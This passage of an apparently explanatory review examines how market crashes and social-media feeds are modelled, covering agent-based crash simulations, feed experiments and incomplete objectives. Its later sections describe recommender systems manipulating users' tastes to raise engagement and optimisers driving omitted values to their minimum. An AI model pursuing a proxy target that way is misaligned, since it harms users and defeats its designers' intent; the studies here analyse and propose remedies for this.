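| Slow automatic switch | 1 second | 100 | £20 million | £1 billion |
| Manager | 5 minutes | 30,000 | £20 million | £1 billion |

The manager makes no difference in either market. In the deep market the selling has already died away by itself, and in the thin one the program sold its last share in less than half a second. If the program traded once a minute, the manager's five-minute delay would allow only five rounds of selling. The program would have sold about £12 million in the thin market, and the manager could prevent nearly all the remaining sales. The manager's effect depends on how many times the program can act during the delay, so the same manager may be quick enough to stop one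 program but too slow for another.

A modeller can therefore leave the manager of a fast program out of the first second of a crash, but not out of the next hour, when managers decide whether to buy back what the program sold, restart it or stay out of the market. Firms that paused their systems on 6 May 2010 had to make these decisions. Switching off a program that is selling reduces sales, but managers can also make matters worse if they switch off a market maker, because that removes bids others need. Hall also noted that similar stop-loss practices can make firms act together. Two firms with different programs might both pull out after a 5% loss, and a simulation that varied only the programs would leave out this source of herding.

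Other decisions take years. Hall described how capital moves towards the traders with the best results, so that a successful program like Val would gradually drive out the people it outperforms. The market might then price more accurately in normal times but lose the variety that helps it absorb a shock. Hall compared this to the 1990s, when other firms hired mathematicians to imitate the hedge fund LTCM, which nearly collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998. A scenario that starts on the morning of a crash has to take the mix of programs as given, but one that covers a decade should let firms change it.

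The modeller also needs to specify what switching off an agent involves. Reuters reports that the US banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty or hijacked agent from other systems and identify the processes it had started. An agent may have started other software before anyone stops it, and orders already waiting at an exchange stay there until someone cancels them. The banks are also planning how to keep working without their agents. A firm with no such plan might hesitate to use the switch, which would add to the delay.

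## Which descriptions reproduce real crashes and real feeds

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth without any news big enough to explain it, and many people blamed portfolio insurers. The crash led Kim and Markowitz to build the first modern simulation of a market made up of interacting investors, to test whether portfolio insurers could destabilise a market (*Investment Rules, Margin, and Market Volatility*, 1989).

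The simulated market has two assets, cash and a single stock, and two kinds of investor. Rebalancers keep half their wealth in shares, so they buy when the price falls. Portfolio insurers hold shares worth a fixed multiple of their cushion, so they sell when the price falls. Investors review their portfolios at random intervals, every five trading days on average. None of them learns or changes strategy.

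When researchers repeated the simulation for the review *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, they gave each of 150 investors $100,000, half of it in shares. The insurers had a floor of $75,000 and a multiplier of 2. If the price falls by 12%, each investor's shares are worth $44,000. An insurer's cushion is then $19,000 and its target $38,000, so it sells $6,000 of shares. A rebalancer has $44,000 in shares and $50,000 in cash, so it buys $3,000. Two rebalancers can therefore absorb the sales of one insurer, and buying matches selling when a third of the investors are insurers. Above a third, a fall in price produces more selling than buying.

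The simulated prices roughly fit this arithmetic. With 50 or 75 insurers among the 150 investors, prices and trading volume generally fluctuated more than with none. At first, volatility was much higher with 75 insurers than with 25. With many more than 75, prices rose and fell in almost regular cycles, which real prices don't do. Instability grew with the share of insurers, with no sharp threshold.

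The share that a market can tolerate also depends on the other investors in it and on whether investors can borrow. *Market volatility and trading strategies* (Krull, 1990), a dissertation that Markowitz supervised, reports that volatility in the original simulation became large with a high proportion of insurers and explosive when investors could buy shares with borrowed money. *Simulating Security Markets in Dynamic and Equilibrium Modes* (Jacobs, Levy and Markowitz, 2010) mixed momentum investors with value investors, who buy what has become cheap. One momentum investor for every ten value investors made prices more volatile. With one for every five, the price of one stock rose from $200 to $20 million and the simulation stopped.

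None of these proportions translates easily to 1987. The Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for President Reagan, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, or roughly 3% of the US market. That is far below a third, but holdings are probably the wrong measure. Simulated investors all review their portfolios every few days, whereas most real shareholders did nothing on 19 October, so insurers accounted for much more of the selling than of the ownership. Krull also mentions the economist Franklin Edwards's objection that mutual funds sold heavily at the same time because their customers were withdrawing money. Kim and Markowitz's market has no mutual funds. Their simulation is good evidence that portfolio insurance can destabilise a market, but it can't show how much of the 1987 crash portfolio insurance caused.

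The model's crashes don't seem to depend on its particular price rule, even though that rule can itself push prices down sharply. If the order book holds only sell orders, the next seller asks about 2% less than the lowest of them, so ten such sellers in a row bring the lowest ask down by 18%. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) points to later work that got about the same results from a much simpler rule, in which the price moves with the gap between supply and demand.

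How a model treats bankrupt investors matters more. The repeated simulation with 75 insurers became much calmer after about 15 periods of 65 trading days because many investors had gone bankrupt and were never replaced. This calm could be mistaken for the market adapting to the insurers. By the end of 100 periods, 67 of the 75 insurers were gone. The bankruptcies were partly due to an arbitrary limit of $8,000 on the random sums that investors deposited or withdrew. Raising the limit to $9,000 for deposits alone greatly reduced the number of bankruptcies.

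The view that starts from market rules does worst of the four on this crash. Gode and Sunder's random traders could not produce the spiral, because their quotes don't depend on whether the price has just fallen. A fixed formula can produce it without any learning. The firm becomes important after the crash, when, as Krull notes, far fewer investment managers used portfolio insurance. A model with a fixed set of strategies cannot show them giving it up.

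### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. At 2:32 p.m. the company launched a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

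High-frequency traders, who use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon started to sell, often to one another. Volume usually gives some idea of how much a market can absorb, but now it came mostly from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. If one contract passed between fast traders ten times, volume rose by ten, and the selling program could sell almost one more. The program therefore sold faster as the market became less able to absorb its sales.

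By 2:45 p.m. the bids waiting in the E-mini order book had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the futures price began to recover when trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling. The sharp moves had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' own systems, and while staff worked out what was happening, some firms quoted much worse prices and others withdrew from the market completely. With hardly any serious quotes left, a few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

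The CME objected to the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in the E-mini and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. More than half of the program's sales took place while the price was rising. These figures weaken the case against the program but don't refute it. When most of the volume consists of traders passing contracts back and forth, a seller with a small share of the volume can still account for a large share of the net selling.

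Others put more weight on the fast traders. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) had data that identified the participants, and *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) cites them for a "hot-potato" effect that made the fall worse. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing and fraud, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. All of these causes could have contributed, but one afternoon is too little data to say how large the crash would have been without any one of them.

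The regulators' account is still useful for judging how to describe the actors. The selling program's system objective was a target of 9% of recent volume, from which a modeller would correctly predict that it would speed up when volume surged, whereas the designer's goal of hedging a portfolio at a reasonable cost would suggest that it would slow down. The five-second pause was a market rule, and the withdrawals involved decisions by firms. Learning has no role in the account, so the Flash Crash is little help in judging whether a model must include the learning method.

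### Three models of a flash crash

In *An Agent Based Model of the E-Mini S&P 500 Applied to Flash Crash Analysis*, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) filled a simulated futures market with the types of trader that Kirilenko and colleagues had identified. Some buy or sell to build up a position, some make markets, some trade at high frequency, and the rest are opportunistic or small traders. Each type has its own typical speed and places its orders in its own part of the book, but otherwise acts at random. Paulin and colleagues list this model among those that reproduce the characteristic fall and recovery of a flash crash.

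But the trader types came from the records of the same crash, so a good fit shows only that these types could have produced it. Predicting a crash the modellers had not seen would be stronger evidence. Because traders within each type behave randomly, the model also can't show why orders stop arriving. A program that has reached its position limit looks the same as one its owner has switched off, although a regulator would need a different remedy for each.

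*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) gives its traders more definite rules. Slow traders choose between following the trend and buying what looks cheap, and are more likely to use whichever has been more profitable. High-frequency traders wait until the price has moved by more than a personal threshold. They then buy or sell with equal probability, quote close to the best available price, and match the size of their order to what is waiting on the other side of the book. Their unfilled orders expire sooner than slow traders' orders.

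Jacob Leal and colleagues counted a flash crash whenever the price in their model dropped by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. They found an average of 8.8 per run with high-frequency traders and none without them. Faster order cancellation made crashes more frequent but shorter. No trader in the model resembles the mutual fund company's program, so the simulated crashes start without a large seller.

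The simulated flash crashes are far too common. Each run has 1,200 one-minute sessions, or about three trading days, and averages almost three crashes a day. Real shares have small flash crashes, but few fall by 5% and recover several times in a normal week. The comparison also changes several things at once, since removing the fast traders removes their thresholds, order sizes and short-lived orders. Varying only the cancellation rate, as Jacob Leal and colleagues did, gives clearer evidence about a cause.

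Paulin and colleagues studied how a crash in one asset spreads to others. They took the traders from Paddrik and colleagues' model, gave each asset its own order book, and added funds that buy several assets with borrowed money. A lender limits each fund's holdings to a multiple of the fund's own money. Suppose the multiple is five, and a fund with £20 million of its own holds assets worth £100 million. If prices fall by 5%, the assets are worth £95 million and the fund's own money falls to £15 million. It can now hold only £75 million of assets, so it has to sell £20 million. The lender's limit makes the fund follow the portfolio insurer's formula, with the debt as the floor and a multiplier of five, although nobody chose it as an investment strategy.

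Forced sales then lower the prices of the other assets the fund sells, and other funds holding those assets have to sell too. When many funds held similar portfolios, diversifying each fund further did not consistently speed up or slow the spread of distress. Greater overlap between portfolios sometimes made the system more stable. Paulin and colleagues concluded that precautions taken before a crash might work better than intervention during one, because distress spreads so quickly.

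Paulin and colleagues chose order-book settings that produce flash crashes, so the crashes are an assumption and the findings concern what happens next. The model has only one exchange and no futures or other contracts linking one asset to another. They call these choices conservative because each leaves out a way for distress to spread. On 6 May, though, the fall moved between futures and shares within minutes, and conflicting data from different exchanges confused traders. The model shows that borrowing is enough to spread a crash, but it doesn't establish that borrowing spread the 6 May crash.

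### Why general features of prices are a weak test

Modellers often check a simulated market against stylised facts, which are features that price data from most markets share. One is fat tails, meaning that very large price moves are more common than a bell curve would imply. Another is volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent periods to continue. Many agent-based models reproduce both, according to *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling* (2019). But they do so through quite different mechanisms, so a match is weaker evidence for a model than it may seem.

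*Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* compares several models. In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, traders regularly replace their worst forecasting rules. The two features appear when traders do this every 250 steps, but when they do it every 1,000 steps, prices stay close to the asset's underlying value. In Lux and Marchesi's model, the features come from traders copying one another. In a version of the minority game, in which the less popular side wins, they come from speculators who stay out of the market and then return together. Later work found that the features fade in the last two models as the number of traders grows, so they may partly reflect the small size of the simulation.

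Random traders can also produce such features, which some researchers have taken as evidence that a market's rules are enough to explain them. Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012), in *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis*, found that in most cases random traders produced unrealistic price movements within the day and returns of the wrong size. To get realistic values, the researchers had to restrict the traders' choices so much that it became hard to call them random. Even then, they could not reproduce real price series. They concluded that features produced in this way are useless for financial engineering.

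This criticism doesn't apply to every random-trader model. Farmer and colleagues' formulas predicted the size of real spreads, which is a stricter test than producing vaguely realistic prices. For example, one model in the *Critical Overview* has fat tails, as real markets do, but they are too fat. In the model, a price move of twice the size is about four times as rare, while in real markets it is 8 to 32 times as rare.

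Testing a model against the statistical patterns in real prices can also mislead about crashes. Jacob Leal and colleagues' market has fat tails and volatility clustering both with and without high-frequency traders, but only one version has flash crashes. A modeller who checked only those two patterns would have no reason to prefer either version. Kim and Markowitz's model matches hardly any of the patterns in real prices, yet it contains a plausible mechanism for the 1987 crash. Discarding it for failing a test that has little to do with its purpose would be a mistake.

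### Simulated feeds

Researchers who simulate feeds have plenty of data on ordinary use, unlike those who simulate crashes, but the recommender's effect is hard to isolate. The usual test hides some of the users' recorded choices and checks whether the recommender can predict them. Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, point out that this test doesn't measure how recommendations change what users do next. They cite simulations in which users who relied too heavily on recommendations made the recommender less accurate over time.

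*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) found that 12 of 15 earlier simulation studies of recommender systems had used software written from scratch, and that simulations disagreed about whether recommenders create echo chambers. Because the software differed, it was hard to tell whether the disagreement came from the theory or the code. T-RECS was meant to give researchers shared components for building such simulations.

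A more recent simulator, described in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025), is also meant to match real platforms. Its users post, share and follow one another while a neural network learns what to recommend. The recommendations affect whom users meet, and the resulting connections become training data for the network, which retrains every five steps. The recommender initially ranked a real interaction above a random alternative 85% of the time, but without retraining this fell to 71% by step 50.

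Koley and Digrajkar tuned the simulation to data from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, then compared it with Bluesky, another social network, without further adjustment. The errors were between about 3% and 6%. This is a proper out-of-sample test, and most feed simulators have been tested less. But the errors are hard to judge without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to assume that Bluesky is the same as Mastodon, and the published figures are enough to calculate the error of that assumption.

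| Measure | Simulation's error on Bluesky | Error from copying Mastodon's value |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (whether a user's contacts know one another) | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Path length (steps between two users) | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Content spread | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Users who stay | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Follows that are mutual | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Tendency of well-connected users to link to one another | 6.3% | 5.4% |
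| Engagement rate | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Shares per view | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Average | 4.8% | 5.3% |

Copying Mastodon's values would have been more accurate than the simulation on five of the eight measures and only slightly worse on average, so the low errors mainly reflect how similar the two networks are. In a separate test, Koley and Digrajkar fitted the simulation to Bluesky's data for January to June 2024 and predicted July to December. The errors rose to 9–15%, which is probably a better guide to how the simulator would perform on a changing platform.

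Neither test covers the effect of switching recommendations on at step 10 instead of step 40, which is the result a platform would most want to know. In the simulation, this changed clustering by about 10% with 100 users and 6% with 5,000. With 10,000 users the difference was 5% and no longer statistically significant. Koley and Digrajkar also contradict themselves about the direction of the effect. In their abstract the early start reduces clustering, but in their explanation of the mechanism the late start does. The recommender's effect is therefore unsettled, even if the simulator matches the network's overall shape.

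### Users who act too often

The users in that simulation follow simple equations. Other researchers use LLM agents in the hope of more lifelike behaviour, but then the model, the prompt and the simulator's rules can all affect the result. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating a simulation into its environment, agents, engine and evaluation, so that a researcher can change one and keep the rest fixed.

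In one experiment, Sarangi and colleagues tested whether an algorithmic feed makes people more active than a feed in date order. The simulated users were voters in a small town's mayoral election, and each saw ten posts at a time. At first they could take up to 12 actions per session, such as liking or replying. Nearly all of them reached that limit, and the type of feed made no meaningful difference. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, users took an average of 16.9 actions with one of the recommenders and 15.6 with the feed in date order.

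People usually take fewer than 16 actions on ten posts, so Sarangi and colleagues tried prompts that asked for more realistic behaviour. The strongest prompt, which told the agents to reason before acting, brought the average down to about two. With that prompt, the differences between feeds also shrank or disappeared, and agents switched from writing posts to liking and replying. With a larger language model, more of the difference between feeds remained. The same experiment could therefore support the claim that algorithmic feeds raise activity or the claim that they don't, depending on the cap, the prompt and the model.

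Calibrating a model to a realistic average is therefore not enough. The prompt fixed the number of actions, but the experiment does not show that a cautious language model choosing two actions responds to a feed as a person would. That evidence has to come from people, and platforms have run field experiments that gave real users different feeds.

Sarangi and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of echo chambers and found a very similar rise in polarisation, 0.590 compared with the original 0.584, although other measures differed more. The pattern held when agents could post, like and reply as on Twitter, but not when the language model was changed. With GPT-4o-mini, the opinions of connected users had a correlation of 0.41, a sign of an echo chamber. With Qwen3.5-4B the correlation was −0.11, so the result can't yet be treated as a finding about social networks.

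### Predictions before a known change

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fitting models to past events. A partial exception is a warning about portfolio insurance, which Jacobs and Levy (2024) recount in *Portfolio insurance, portfolio theory, market simulation, and risks of portfolio leverage*. In January 1983, almost five years before the crash, Jacobs wrote a memorandum warning executives at the insurer Prudential that the strategy's automatic selling could destabilise markets and cause the insurance itself to fail. Prudential decided not to offer the product. Jacobs identified the mechanism correctly from the formula alone, but he didn't predict the date or size of a crash, so a decade without one would not have proved him wrong.

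A stricter test would use a change announced in advance, such as a new exchange rule or a new set of ranking weights. Before the change took effect, modellers would publish their predictions, the version of the model, the quantity they will measure and the range that would count as success. They would also include a simple baseline, such as a prediction of no change, to avoid the problem with the Bluesky figures. Rule changes are much more frequent than crashes, so modellers could build up a record of a model's accuracy.

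They could also separate the four views. If an exchange announced a rule that every order must stay in the book for at least half a second, market makers could no longer cancel a quote the instant news arrives.

| Description of the traders | Predicted effect on the spread | When |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with other order rates unchanged | Narrower, because fewer orders are cancelled | As soon as the rule starts |
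| Optimisers that know the rule | Wider, to cover losses on quotes they can't cancel | As soon as the rule starts |
| Trial-and-error learners | Wider, perhaps by too much | After they have lost money |
| Firms that redesign their programs | Wider if some firms leave | Possibly before the rule starts |

The first row follows from Farmer and colleagues' formula, in which a lower cancellation rate reduces the spread. The other rows are rough because they give only directions, and a real model would also have to give amounts. Real markets contain all of these traders, so the result might be a mixture. Even so, if the spread widened on the day of the announcement, that would be hard to explain with a model that contained only the programs.

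Regulators can make such a test more informative by applying a change to some shares and not others. Starting in 2016, the SEC had exchanges raise the smallest price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller companies and kept a control group. Comparing the two groups removes much of the doubt about whether something else moved the market at the same time.

For feeds, Koley and Digrajkar propose a similar experiment: new servers would switch on recommendations at randomly chosen times, and researchers would measure clustering 30 days later. The experiment would need many servers because clustering already varies between Mastodon servers from about 0.65 to 0.71, a wider gap than the 6% effect the simulation gives for 5,000 users. Koley and Digrajkar would also have to state in advance whether they expect recommendations to raise or lower clustering.

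## What engagement and profit targets leave out

A program can hit its target and still do harm, because the target covers only part of what people care about. The portfolio insurer's target leaves out the price other investors get for their shares. X's formula gives a reply from an angry user the same weight as a reply from a delighted one. A scenario that copies such a target represents the system's objective correctly, but it will show the omitted effects only if the author adds them separately.

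Targets omit at least five kinds of thing, and each needs a different repair.

| What the target omits | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on others | A fund's selling lowers the value of everyone else's shares | Charge the program for moving the price |
| Effects that arrive late | A misleading headline wins a click today and loses a reader next year | Plan over a longer period |
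| Legality | A program earns as much from a manipulated price as from a good forecast | Forbid the conduct |
| The system's influence on what it measures | A recommender changes users' tastes, then scores well on the new ones | Compare them with users who had a different feed |
| Wants that behaviour does not reveal | A user scrolls for an hour and wishes they hadn't | Ask the user |

One repair can make another omission worse. Planning over a longer period, for instance, gives a recommender more opportunity to change its users' tastes.

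### When the omitted value falls to its minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete target does more harm than good. In their model, a designer values several attributes of the world, and a machine's target includes only some of them. The designer prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

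Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included attribute, so the state would not be final.

The gains might still outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the designer's total value eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, which usually follows from diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

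Suppose a feed has two attributes, engagement and well-being, whose sum cannot exceed 10 because users' attention is limited. The designer values the first five points of each attribute at 2 each and any further points at 0.5 each. Each point below zero subtracts 2 from the total value. The target includes only engagement.

| Engagement | Well-being | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 + 11.5 = 15.5 |
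| 5 | 5 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.5 + 0 = 12.5 |
| 20 | −10 | 17.5 − 20 = −2.5 |

Raising engagement helps at first, because the feed started with too little of it. After 5, each extra point adds 0.5 through engagement but subtracts 2 through lower well-being, and once engagement passes 8 the designer is worse off than if the feed had been left alone. The final result depends on how far well-being can fall. If it could not fall below 4, the designer would finish with 18.5, which is still better than the start. If it can fall without limit, the loss is unlimited too. If the designer valued every point of either attribute equally, trading one for the other would cause no loss.

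Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the target includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the recommender optimizes this target, total value to the designer rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the target includes.

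The theorems describe optimisation carried to its limit, and no platform has gone that far. They give good reason to expect that a better optimiser with the same incomplete target will eventually produce worse results for its designer. But they don't show whether a particular feed has already passed the point where results start to decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the target is a real gain. In the example, holding well-being at 8 would keep engagement at 2, so the remedy would prevent both the harm and the benefit. It works better when some resources are unused or when the target includes several attributes that the machine can trade against one another.

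The other remedy is to revise the target at regular intervals. At each check, the designer includes in the target whatever is currently most valuable for the resources it uses, and stops the machine when nothing stands out. Here, the machine would pursue engagement up to 5 and then stop. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. If the machine might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, switching it off immediately is the safest choice in the worst case.

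The combined remedy revises the target repeatedly and holds everything outside it fixed. With some further assumptions about the shape of the designer's values and the limits on resources, it reaches the best possible state. All of these remedies require someone to know the state of the omitted attributes. X changes its ranking weights often, but that resembles the second remedy only if X also measures what the weights leave out.

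### Clicks and considered wishes

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a platform that targets engagement can fail its users even if its only aim is to make them happy, because people don't always want what they click on. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, though if it had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

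Their user has two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", carries on to the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the forward-looking one, "system 2", decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. An item is worth v on average while the interest lasts, and nothing afterwards, and the time spent on any item costs W. The averages are

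items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items the user then consumed on impulse. System 2 anticipates those wasted items and doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative.

Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and, to begin with, q = 0.8 and p = 0.

| Content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
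|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer (q = 0.83) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly more moreish still (p = 0.75) | 0 | 0, because the user has quit |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes add one item, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen until the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

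Moreish content is not always bad. In another of their examples, the more moreish content is also more valuable, so engagement and the user's welfare rise together for a while and then diverge. The platform has to find out where that happens, which it can't do from session lengths.

Counting return visits, as FeedRec does, only partly solves the problem. In this model, the user at p = 0.7 still comes back because a visit is worth slightly more than nothing, and a retention measure would show a problem only after the user had left. Real people may be worse off, because the model assumes users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. The model also treats what users want on reflection as what they really want, which is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling but less obviously so for someone who merely thinks they ought to read more news.

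### Recommenders that change tastes

The users in that model have fixed tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the feed can change users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them or because people who hold them click more. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore gain by moving users towards those tastes.

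For example, suppose a user clicks on gardening videos half the time. They click on celebrity gossip only 30% of the time at first, but 80% of the time after five visits of seeing nothing else. Over five visits, gardening gets 2.5 clicks and gossip 1.5. Over 20 visits, gardening gets 10 and gossip 13.5. A recommender that considers one visit at a time will choose gardening, while one that plans over 20 will choose gossip, although both count only clicks.

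Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes shifted partly in response to what they expected the feed to offer. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise longer-term engagement. They then scored each recommender's choices against the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

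| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, but its choices were worth nothing by the standards users began with. The penalised version largely avoided this by adding the other two scores to its objective. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which is a large loss for a platform that depends on engagement. It left the penalised system with less engagement than the recommender that didn't plan at all.

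The simulation is evidence that such shifts are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which manipulating tastes would benefit the recommender. Their penalty is also awkward because people often change their tastes for good reasons, and a recommender that penalised every change would keep a beginner on beginner's material. The random feed is a crude attempt to allow for natural change, since nobody's tastes develop by watching videos at random.

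### Do users value what the feed selects?

To measure the values that a real feed omits, researchers usually ask people about particular posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a random order.

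Twitter users wanted to see the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the latest tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political choices less (by 0.18). Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about the opposing political side. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. For political posts at least, time spent did not reliably show what users said they wanted.

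Milli and colleagues also tested re-ranking the tweets by what each user had asked for. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking users therefore revealed preferences that their clicks had not, but did little for the people under attack. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since each user had only about 20, half of them selected for engagement.

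Unlike Milli and colleagues, who took a snapshot of a feed they didn't control, William Brady's team could build the feeds it studied, because Bluesky lets outsiders do so. The team recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans active on Bluesky for an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, 2026). According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the engagement-ranked feed amplified moral and emotional content and posts from the user's own side, and made users worse at perceiving social norms. A chronological feed and one designed to show more diverse posts both contained less contentious material, and users still had a positive experience.

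### Effects on political attitudes

It is harder to show that a feed changes what people believe. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. In related experiments, researchers removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources, and also found no effect on attitudes.

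Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch from one feed to the other, in each direction, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off.

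Turning the algorithm off changed no political attitudes, which matches the Meta result. Turning it on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users who had switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

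Gauthier and colleagues traced the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their date-ordered feeds too. Users who switched away from it kept following the same accounts. Even a date-ordered feed therefore partly reflects the algorithm's earlier influence on whom the user follows. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their baseline, which could have led them to underestimate the algorithm's long-run influence.

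The explanation is plausible but uncertain. People who had already chosen the date-ordered feed may respond differently from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The evidence on followed accounts among people who began with the date-ordered feed comes from only 556 users. Still, the experiment exposes a gap in the earlier reasoning, because switching an algorithm on may have had an effect even if switching it off has none.

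Changing particular posts in a feed can affect hostility between parties, although changing the whole feed did not. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer before the 2024 election. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down for some participants and adding more for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

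Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. While using X, the first group also felt less angry and sad, and the second group felt more so, but these mood differences had disappeared by the final survey. The effects on warmth are small and the estimates imprecise. The increase in warmth, for example, could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the effects came from one week of changed feeds, and showing fewer hostile posts had the opposite effect to showing more, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

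A scenario should therefore not use a single number for "the effect of the algorithm", because the measured effect depends on whether the experiment adds or removes the algorithm, which posts the experiment changes, and which attitude it measures. None of these experiments covers how people learn to write whatever the ranking promotes, which would change every user's feed, including the control group's.

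### What a different target costs

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent on X, likes or reposts when hostile posts were demoted, which suggests that a platform could demote them without losing business, though a study of that size could have missed a small difference. They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

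In a larger test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) assigned 9,386 people to normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once from September 2024 to February 2025. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another also demoted insults and outrage. The others added news from credible sources, posts that defied political stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

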